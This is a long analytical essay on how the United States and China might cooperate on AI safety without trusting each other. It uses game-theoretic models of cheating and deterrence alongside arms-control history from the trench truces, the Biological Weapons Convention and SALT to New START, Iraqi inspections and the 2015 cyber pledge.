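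Even if the winner of an AI race takes all, rival states should both want to avoid building an AI that nobody controls, because it would give no country an advantage. They could agree on that and keep competing over everything else.

### Chips and distillation

Most of the open conflict over AI concerns things that benefit one side at the other's expense. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. Selling chips to China earns Nvidia money and gives China compute that its armed forces might use. The American government evidently cares more about the possible military use than the revenue.

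The other dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention accusations that developers have done this to competitors' models through ordinary customer access. They note that distillation can erase a substantial part of the leader's lead, even without theft of the model itself. It therefore helps the country that is behind at the expense of the one in front. It also weakens the case for a race, because a lead that competitors can reduce this way is unlikely to let anyone dominate the world.

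Despite these disputes, the two countries still share an interest in avoiding a disaster. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, including while they negotiated the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the disputes can prevent a deal if one government makes cooperation on safety conditional on a concession on chips, as China tried to do in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026, China agreed to set up the AI incident channel even though the American proposal had left chips out.

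## How agreements hold when either side may cheat

A shared interest can lead two rivals to an agreement, but each may then do even better by cheating while the other complies. The third premise in the argument for cooperation without trust is that rivals can make sure neither gains by cheating.

### Why repetition helps

Suppose states A and B have agreed not to build a certain AI weapon, but face a prisoner's dilemma. In the notation used earlier, a state gets 5 (T) if it cheats while the other complies, 3 (R) if both comply, 1 (P) if both cheat and 0 (S) if it complies while the other cheats. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

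Governments that sign an agreement usually have to choose repeatedly whether to comply or cheat. Suppose each warns the other that it will abandon the agreement for good if it discovers cheating. A state must then weigh what it would gain by cheating now against what it would lose later. The later loss counts for more when the state has a higher δ, the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9 and a round lasts a year, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or expects the agreement to collapse soon for some other reason.

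A state that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. A state whose cheating stays hidden for L rounds gets T in each of those rounds and P ever after, which is worth

(T × (1 − δ^L) + P × δ^L) / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or one half. The table gives the lowest δ at which complying is at least as good as cheating, both for these payoffs and for a case in which cheating brings a decisive lead and T rises to 20.

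| | Discovery after 1 round | Discovery after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **T = 5** | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| **T = 20** | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Most governments would meet a threshold of 0.50, which requires them to value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. Hardly any would meet a threshold of 0.97. A state that saw a 5 per cent chance each year of the agreement ending anyway would fall short, because it would value next year's benefits at no more than 0.95 of this year's.

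Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat in every round, each still does best to cheat. The threat of punishment also weakens if both know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both have a reason to cheat then. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

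### Truces between the trenches

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, described this kind of cooperation between soldiers at war in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He drew on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research into the Western Front in the First World War, where the same small units often faced each other for weeks. In many quiet sectors, British and German soldiers stopped trying to kill each other, usually without negotiating. Some truces began at mealtimes. Gunners shelled the same spots at the same hours so the enemy could keep clear. Snipers sometimes fired at one point on a wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show that they could hit the enemy if they chose. If one side broke the truce, the other might fire back two or three shells for each one it received.

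Soldiers in opposing trenches didn't need to trust each other to keep a truce. Each unit left the other alone because it knew the other could retaliate. Generals ended many of these truces by ordering raids on enemy trenches. A gunner could miss on purpose, but a unit could not easily fake a raid when headquarters expected prisoners or casualties.

The trench truces are a poor guide to AI for three reasons. Soldiers knew at once when the other side had opened fire, so L was as short as possible. No single shot could win the war, which kept T low. And the truces were kept by the men who would have been killed in the fighting, against their commanders' wishes, whereas governments that bargain over AI are more like the commanders.

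### When cheating ends the contest

The most serious objection to relying on repetition for AI is the risk of a breakout, in which one side reaches a forbidden capability before the other can respond. Even the bottom row of the table assumes that a cheater goes back to P once its rival finds out. If the cheater's lead is decisive, the rival may have no way to punish it.

Suppose that after discovery the cheater gets W in each round instead of P. The condition for complying becomes

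δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − W)

If W is as large as R, the right-hand side is at least 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough. Patience does not help a state resist cheating if the rounds after cheating would be at least as good for it as cooperation. Cold War agreements rarely faced this problem, because a superpower that caught the other cheating still had thousands of nuclear weapons. A state that fell far behind in AI might have nothing comparable, although any nuclear weapons it had would be hard for its rival to ignore.

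Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of AI chips with built-in controls, treat cheating as a single gamble on winning the race. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. U is the value of winning, d is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w is the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Losing counts as 0, the same as catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is better when

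U × (1 − d) × w < 1

In the main example, U is 1.5 and d is 0.1, so a state should comply unless it puts its chance of winning, w, above 74 per cent. If its rival would quickly discover the cheating and start racing too, w would be close to one half and cheating would be worth only about 0.68. By this reckoning, fast discovery can deter cheating even when nobody could punish the winner afterwards, because it makes the cheater less likely to win.

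The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If U is 2, the limit on w falls from 74 to 56 per cent, and a leader who also thinks that catastrophe has only a 1 per cent chance would cheat with a barely better than even chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent chance of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But leaders act on their own estimates, which may be much lower. The model also overstates how well the agreement would hold, because it treats defeat as no better than extinction. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state would probably rather lose to other people than to an AI, and that makes racing more attractive.

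A country that is far ahead may not want to sign an agreement. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race, then racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than an agreement that treats both sides equally. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to make up the difference. Scott Bessent's talk of a large American lead matters even if he exaggerates, because a government that believes it is winning will demand more in return for signing.

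### Germ weapons under a ban

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst known case of cheating on an arms agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

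In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, recalls that the outbreak remained a mystery until relations thawed, because only the kind of access Moscow refused could have revealed the cause. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

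Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. With the original payoffs and one-year rounds, a state that can hide its cheating for fourteen years complies only if its δ is at least 0.95. Even that assumes discovery would bring a penalty. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969 for its own reasons and did not threaten to take them up again, so the Soviet leaders risked only embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some other agreements.

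Soviet officials may not have believed that the United States had ended its biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat easily, and the United States had no good way to show that it was complying.

### Krasnoyarsk and the case for imperfect agreements

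Many American politicians conclude from such cases that signing anything with a state that cheats is useless. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue instead that states sign agreements in bad times as well as good, that they "can and often do negotiate without trusting" the other side to comply, and that an agreement can be worth keeping even when someone violates it.

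The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers drafted while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War, is a better example of an agreement made in bad times than the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and signed only after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy.

On trust, Egel and Vaynman say that a state needs only to judge that the other side sees benefits in cooperating. This judgement is close to trust as Andrew Kydd defines it, but it concerns the other side's interests, and a state can reach it while expecting some cheating.

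One example of cheating is the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, to prevent either side from laying the groundwork for a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood deep inside the Soviet Union and looked out across Soviet land. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviets said they were building it to track objects in space, and did not admit until 1989 that it broke the treaty. Some Americans wanted to leave the treaty, or at least to refuse any new ones until Moscow had corrected the violation. The United States instead stayed in the treaty and protested for six years while negotiating the 1987 missile treaty and large cuts to long-range weapons. The Soviets eventually agreed to tear down the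 radar, which they had never finished.

Egel and Vaynman also point to the Open Skies Treaty. American officials had complained about Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but flights under the treaty still gave the United States useful information during Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. The United States could share pictures from these flights without exposing its spies.

The biological weapons case shows the limits of this argument. The radar was the size of a large building and was of no use until it was finished. The Americans found it years before it could have benefited the Soviets, so they could be patient. The germ programme was useful to the Soviet military from early on, and the Americans had no proof of it for over a decade. The convention had no monitoring, so it provided nothing like the Open Skies photographs.

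The United States was probably still no worse off with the convention than without it, because it had already given up germ weapons and the Soviets would presumably have built theirs anyway. The convention also gave Washington and London grounds to press Yeltsin for access to Russian sites in 1992. But a state that had given up a vital weapon in exchange for the Soviet promise would have been in serious danger. Egel and Vaynman are right about slow, visible violations and about promises that a state would have made without the other side, but their case is much weaker for a secret violation that could decide a war.

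Agreements also differ in how easily members can retaliate. In a treaty between two states, each can retaliate directly against the other, and Chayes finds few violations of the Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow. Egel and Vaynman note that states in a treaty with many members commit themselves to a general standard instead of trading one act for another. If one member of the biological weapons ban cheats, the others can hardly respond by making biological weapons themselves.

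### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The nearest precedent for a US–China promise about AI is the one Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015. Each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets or other intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly help anyone else do so, to give companies a commercial advantage. Jones Day's *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge* (2015) noted that the announcement was short on details. The two governments also set up a high-level dialogue, to meet twice a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the dialogue was meant to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity.

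The security company FireEye tracked the hacking in *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. In data going back to early 2013, FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 break-ins for April 2014. Lawfare read FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month from the autumn of 2015. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (June 2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

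But most of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and the company thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. It attributed the overall trend to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first time it had brought such charges against another government's personnel. Shortly before the summit, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

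It is therefore hard to say how much the promise itself reduced the hacking. The threat of sanctions may have led to both the promise and the drop in hacking. That would still fit the third premise, since China would have held back to avoid a penalty. The figures are also uncertain, because FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mainly through its customers, and would have detected fewer break-ins if the hackers had become more careful. Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise.

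It was unclear whether those break-ins violated the pledge, because the two presidents had ruled out theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security. Investigators can often work out what a hacker took, but not who will use it. FireEye, for example, saw hackers collect data on navigation technology, which could help an army, a company or both.

The dispute returned under Donald Trump. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was still supporting cyber theft from American companies. According to Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds*, American officials also said China had largely denied any problem with its policies on technology transfer and intellectual property. By then the administration had placed tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese goods, partly over these complaints. A month later, American prosecutors charged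 two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign that the Justice Department said broke the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusation, and the pledge included no agreed procedure for deciding who was right.

### New START, before and after its expiry

The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia far more exact obligations. Each could deploy at most 1,550 long-range nuclear weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*) and a total of 700 missiles and heavy bombers (Good Authority, *Good to Know*). The treaty took effect in February 2011, and in 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

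Inspections under New START had been on hold since 2020 because of the pandemic. On 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally suspended inspections and the exchange of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. President Vladimir Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine, but said that Russia would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data, and it also stayed within the limits. Each side therefore broke only part of the treaty, which would not happen if discovering a breach always ended cooperation for good.

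New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a new and better one. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month informal understanding. Moscow confirmed this, but American officials did not. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

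Lavrov was offering reciprocity without an agreement. The arrangement can last for some time if neither side wants the expense of a larger arsenal. But it is fragile without inspections or exchanged data, because either side may suspect that the other is secretly exceeding the limit. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that if Washington abandoned the limits first, Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could.

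The two governments have made little progress since. In July, Vedomosti's *Рябков: США выбрали гонку вооружений* (2026) ("Ryabkov: The US Has Chosen an Arms Race") reported the Russian deputy foreign minister's complaint that Washington had refused to observe the limits voluntarily. At the end of September, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

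American restraint, if it continues, may have little to do with Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. That would weaken the case for more long-range nuclear weapons, though the review would also give smaller, tactical ones a larger role.

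On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contains no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

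The United States and Russia accepted New START's limits for fifteen years, although in theory its known end date should have undermined it from the start. Both could hope for another treaty, and neither would have gained much from a few more warheads. The treaty ran into trouble over Ukraine, a dispute it did not cover. The same could happen to an AI agreement between the United States and China if they came into conflict over Taiwan.

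### Making cheating less attractive

In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what a government would do after detecting a violation. Chayes returns to the question because the answer is often disappointing. The obvious punishment is to leave the agreement, but that also ends whatever good the agreement was doing. A government may therefore tolerate a lot of cheating, and a cheater can count on this. The remedy is to give governments milder responses that they would actually use.

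Small steps reduce what a state can gain by cheating at any one time. Suppose two states give up one type of AI weapon each year instead of a whole class at once, and this lowers T from 5 to 3.5. If cheating takes four rounds to discover, the δ needed falls from 0.84 to 0.67. Small steps also allow small reprisals, since a state can answer a violation by delaying its next step. They work badly for a capability that a state either has or lacks, such as an AI that could win a war, because all of its value may come from the final step.

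A withdrawal clause lets a state leave lawfully if it warns the others first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in December 2001 before leaving in June 2002. States sign more readily when they know they can leave. But a state can use the clause to prepare a breakout, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The notice period protects the other members only if it lasts longer than the breakout would, and nobody knows how long an AI breakout would take.

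Consultative commissions let officials discuss a suspicious act before their governments decide it was cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972, and its members argued over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Chayes, a former American air force official, read its classified minutes and found "little cooperation and much finger pointing" in the Reagan years. She still thinks the continuing conversation was worthwhile. A commission could do more for AI, where honest confusion is more likely. An unexplained training run might be a violation, a mistake or a permitted project that somebody forgot to report.

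Restorable sanctions punish a cheater without ending the agreement. Egel and Vaynman cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the other parties could bring back, or "snap back", the sanctions they had lifted. UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even automatic sanctions depend on other states to apply them.

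The Security Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, since both have a veto. They would have to punish each other directly, for example by the United States withholding licences for advanced chips or China restricting exports of rare earths. 玉渊谭天's demand for consequences when a side fails to report an incident would need penalties like these. But a penalty deters cheating only if the other side can avoid it by complying. Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026 without accusing China of breaking any promise about AI safety. If it intends to restrict chips whatever China does, it cannot also offer access to them as a reward for keeping an agreement.

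Aarne and Petrie consider building the penalty into the chips themselves. Each chip would periodically need a new permit signed by the major powers, and would lock if none arrived. A cheater could lose the use of its computers without a debate over sanctions. But a country might refuse to sign in order to extract unrelated concessions. Worse, a country that had secretly defeated the locks on its own chips could let everyone else's permits lapse by refusing to sign. Rivals might therefore prefer chips that only report violations, even though such chips could not stop them. If an agreement that relied on reporting alone broke down, both sides could turn all their computers to the forbidden work at once.

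### Sabotage as a threat

A state can also try to deter a breakout without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that if one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since every major power could do this, none could expect to win by racing ahead. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the great powers.

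Cooperation in repeated games depends on the threat of later retaliation, which would not deter a state that is about to win. The proposal addresses this weakness because sabotage would come before that state had won. It also needs no trust and hardly any communication.

The main objection is that a rival would not know when to strike. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can wait until the enemy has attacked, because enough of its submarines will survive to hit back. A government that relies on sabotage has to act beforehand, based on a guess about what its rival's AI will be able to do. Suppose that state A would lose 100 units if its rival came to dominate it, and that an attack on the rival's data centres is sure to work but has a 20 per cent chance of starting a war in which A would lose 300. The expected loss from attacking is then 60, so A should strike only if it thinks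 a decisive breakthrough is more than 60 per cent likely. Evidence that strong may arrive too late. If A usually has much weaker evidence, its rival can treat the threat as a bluff.

The precedents for sabotage involve weaker targets. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges in Iran around 2010, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Without an agreement, China and the United States also have not settled which AI projects each will tolerate and which it will attack, so neither can make itself safe by limiting its own projects to those the other accepts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this clear and to be more open about their projects, which would be a partial return to arms control. Otherwise, a government that expected sabotage would have good reason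 to hide its data centres, and its rival would then know even less about when to strike.

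## Inspection and intelligence in place of trust

Penalties deter only cheating that is detected, and they work best when it is detected early. The fourth premise in the argument for cooperation without trust is that rivals can detect cheating in time without exposing vital secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that if monitoring is good enough, a state will catch cheating at once and respond, "so that there is no need for trust". They then ask why governments so seldom make arms control agreements.

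The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output. Rivals arm to gain leverage in disputes, and in principle they could negotiate the same outcome without the spending. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would arm in secret. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete. Although a government cannot easily prove how hard it would fight, it can let foreigners verify that it is not building missiles, so they ask why it refuses.

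### A deal checked by intelligence alone

In their model, state B could arm and state A would like to prevent it. The two divide something both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. Without a deal, B arms because a stronger B can demand a larger share. A then accepts this, arms in response or attacks, all of which waste resources. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A gives it more than its present strength would win. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would have done without a deal.

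A can always watch B from outside. Diplomats call the satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that a state uses to check another without its help national technical means. A deal that relies on these alone can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here λ is the chance in each period that secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the two states together gain from a deal. B loses k in each period in which it tries to arm, and G is how much better off B would be armed than punished. As before, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one.

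The right-hand side is B's temptation, the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. A can take away at most S, because A would do better without the deal if it had promised B more than that. A learns of the cheating either by detecting it or because B succeeds and reveals its new weapons to win a larger share.

Suppose that δ is 0.95, S is 2, k is 0.05 and G is 10. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the deal holds when τ is at least 0.42. If the chance is 20 per cent, τ must be at least 0.97, which hardly any intelligence service could promise. (S and G stay fixed here for illustration. In the full model both depend on how each state would do without a deal, so they can change with λ.)

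An agreement needs much less monitoring when a state has less to gain by cheating. If G falls from 10 to 5 in the harder case, the τ needed drops from 0.97 to about 0.34. This is why Coe and Vaynman think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban. A few hidden bombs matter less to a rival that has a hundred of its own.

### When inspectors see too much

If intelligence is not good enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting on itself. But inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. For the deal to hold, A must therefore also prefer keeping it to exploiting what the inspections reveal.

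President Dwight Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955, a forerunner of the later treaty, ran into this problem. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air and exchange blueprints of their military establishments. SIPRI notes that American leaders did fear a surprise attack, which the flights could have helped to rule out. But the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked an accurate list of targets. Moscow refused. Inspection would have reduced Washington's need for trust but increased Moscow's, since Moscow would have had to trust Washington not to use the photographs for an attack.

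The two requirements can leave no workable level of inspection. Suppose that, in the example above, A would rather exploit B's openness than keep the deal once τ rises above 0.6. When secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success, any level from 0.42 to 0.6 satisfies both sides. When the chance is 20 per cent, A needs 0.97 to be reassured and B cannot safely go beyond 0.6, so they make no deal even though one would leave both better off. (The lower limit would shift somewhat if A's punishment were to attack while B was still open.)

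The trade-off is worst when an activity is small, quick or easy to disguise and takes place near other secrets. Factories that make nuclear explosives are few, large and slow. Turning the explosives into bombs takes less space and looks like ordinary weapons testing, so checking it could mean visiting many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They think critics who wanted perfect monitoring were asking for something Iran could not safely accept.

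Their model also implies that if openness revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat. B would lose nothing by opening completely, and A would see any cheating as soon as it began. A could then respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would not have weakened it, and both states would have saved the cost of arming in the meantime. This holds even for a decisive weapon that A could counter only slowly. In the simpler game used earlier to discuss breakout, no amount of patience could stop a state from cheating if it expected to win, but here A can also offer B a larger share in return for restraint.

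The corollary depends on how soon A can begin to respond. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove it for very short periods, in which B makes little progress before A's response can begin. If B had a 25 per cent chance of success in a single period in the example above, its temptation would be about 2.3, while the heaviest punishment A could threaten would be 1.9, even if A detected every attempt. A late start to A's response makes a deal harder to sustain, because B could complete a breakout before A acted, even under perfect inspection. A slow response does not, since it would be just as slow without a deal.

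### Battleships, armies and aircraft

Coe and Vaynman first test the theory on the period between the world wars. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and restrained naval building until the mid-1930s. They did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, in a dockyard that any spy could watch, and the British Admiralty called inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns "clearly unnecessary". It accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded their limit, but this did not decide the naval balance.

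The same governments never agreed to limit their armies or air forces. A country with conscription could call up trained civilians within weeks, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have told whether a rival was preparing to do either. British and French officials thought inspection could work because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. They were somewhat too confident, since from the mid-1920s the German army secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where the supervisors could not inspect.

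Britain would not accept such inspectors at home, mainly because they would expose its weakness. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack, and France might stop believing that promise if its inspectors saw how low the stocks were. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines. But France would not limit its forces without inspections to assure it that Germany remained weaker.

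This is Coe and Vaynman's best case, because the weapons differ while the governments and years are largely the same. They also looked for signs that states had limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones, and found that each state called the weapons it relied on defensive. But monitoring was not the only obstacle on land. Germany demanded equality with France and France wanted to stay ahead, and they would have disagreed about that even if each could have counted all of the other's rifles.

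### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range nuclear forces and missile defences at existing levels and let inspectors verify the freeze. The Soviets refused the inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials had privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants either, because the visits might reveal how American warheads worked.

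Eight years later the two governments signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. National technical means were the only check on compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other side needed to verify. The negotiators limited silos and submarine launch tubes instead of missiles, because satellite images could show the launchers but not missiles stored in a warehouse.

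Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites, which are probably part of the explanation. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so what changed was how much the images showed and how far officials relied on them. Coe and Vaynman also note in the appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had more land-based missile launchers than the United States and much more reason to accept a freeze. The comparison cannot separate these two causes.

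SALT I left out what satellites could not see, including the number of warheads on each missile. In the 1970s both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew by thousands. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, recalled that President Richard Nixon had told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple warheads. SIPRI quotes Smith's view that Nixon "must have known" that this demand stood little chance. The trade-off between verification and military secrecy may have made such a ban impossible, but the White House may also have used it as an excuse. Moscow first accepted inspections of this kind on its own soil in the 1987 missile treaty, after negotiators had found ways to limit what inspectors would see.

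### Iraq's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to make sure it did. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors for years, and in March 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

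Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to get past his guards. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger in captured recordings, and nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

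Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, argues instead in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq's leaders could not decide how much to confess, because both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that other countries would lift sanctions. The leaders also struggled to control their own officials. The Belfer Center notes that Iraqi officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after August 1995, when Saddam ordered full cooperation. Saddam's fear for his safety explains the blocked palace visits well, but not why officials disobeyed his order to cooperate.

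Iraq also fits the model badly in one respect. In the model, A's intelligence may miss arming but never produces a false alarm, whereas American analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq was arming. They knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change their main results, but frequent ones would make a deal harder because a state might be punished even if it complied.

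They also claim that without the trade-off, the United States would have been convinced that Iraq was complying, and there would have been no war. As evidence that full transparency was possible, they cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion and established the truth. But by then Saddam's government had fallen, so it had no secrets to protect. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, visited palaces and found no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but the invasion still went ahead.

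Whether better inspections could have prevented the Iraq War depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, no amount of openness about weapons would have prevented the invasion.

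### What three settings can prove

Coe and Vaynman calculate from inflation-adjusted military spending that the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. They infer that the trade-off may explain a substantial part of all failures to control arms.

The 40 per cent figure measures how large these arms races were, not how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented if inspections had been safe. Soviet and American budgets also paid for wars, alliances and weapons that neither side considered limiting. The researchers chose three cases with different periods, weapons and kinds of state, and finding the problem in all three is good evidence that it is not peculiar to nuclear weapons or superpowers. But in all three, governments discussed monitoring at length and left records of what worried them. The cases leave out rivals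 that never negotiated, some of which may not have wanted a deal. They therefore show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not how often it is the main reason rivals fail to reach one.

Talks can also fail because one side prefers to go on arming, as the disarmament talks of 1955 did. On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields from the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate welcomed this as a reversal of Soviet policy, but the United States then broke off the talks and, as SIPRI recounts, later withdrew its own earlier proposals. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes from declassified documents that Washington did not favour an agreement at the time. More acceptable inspections would therefore not have helped.

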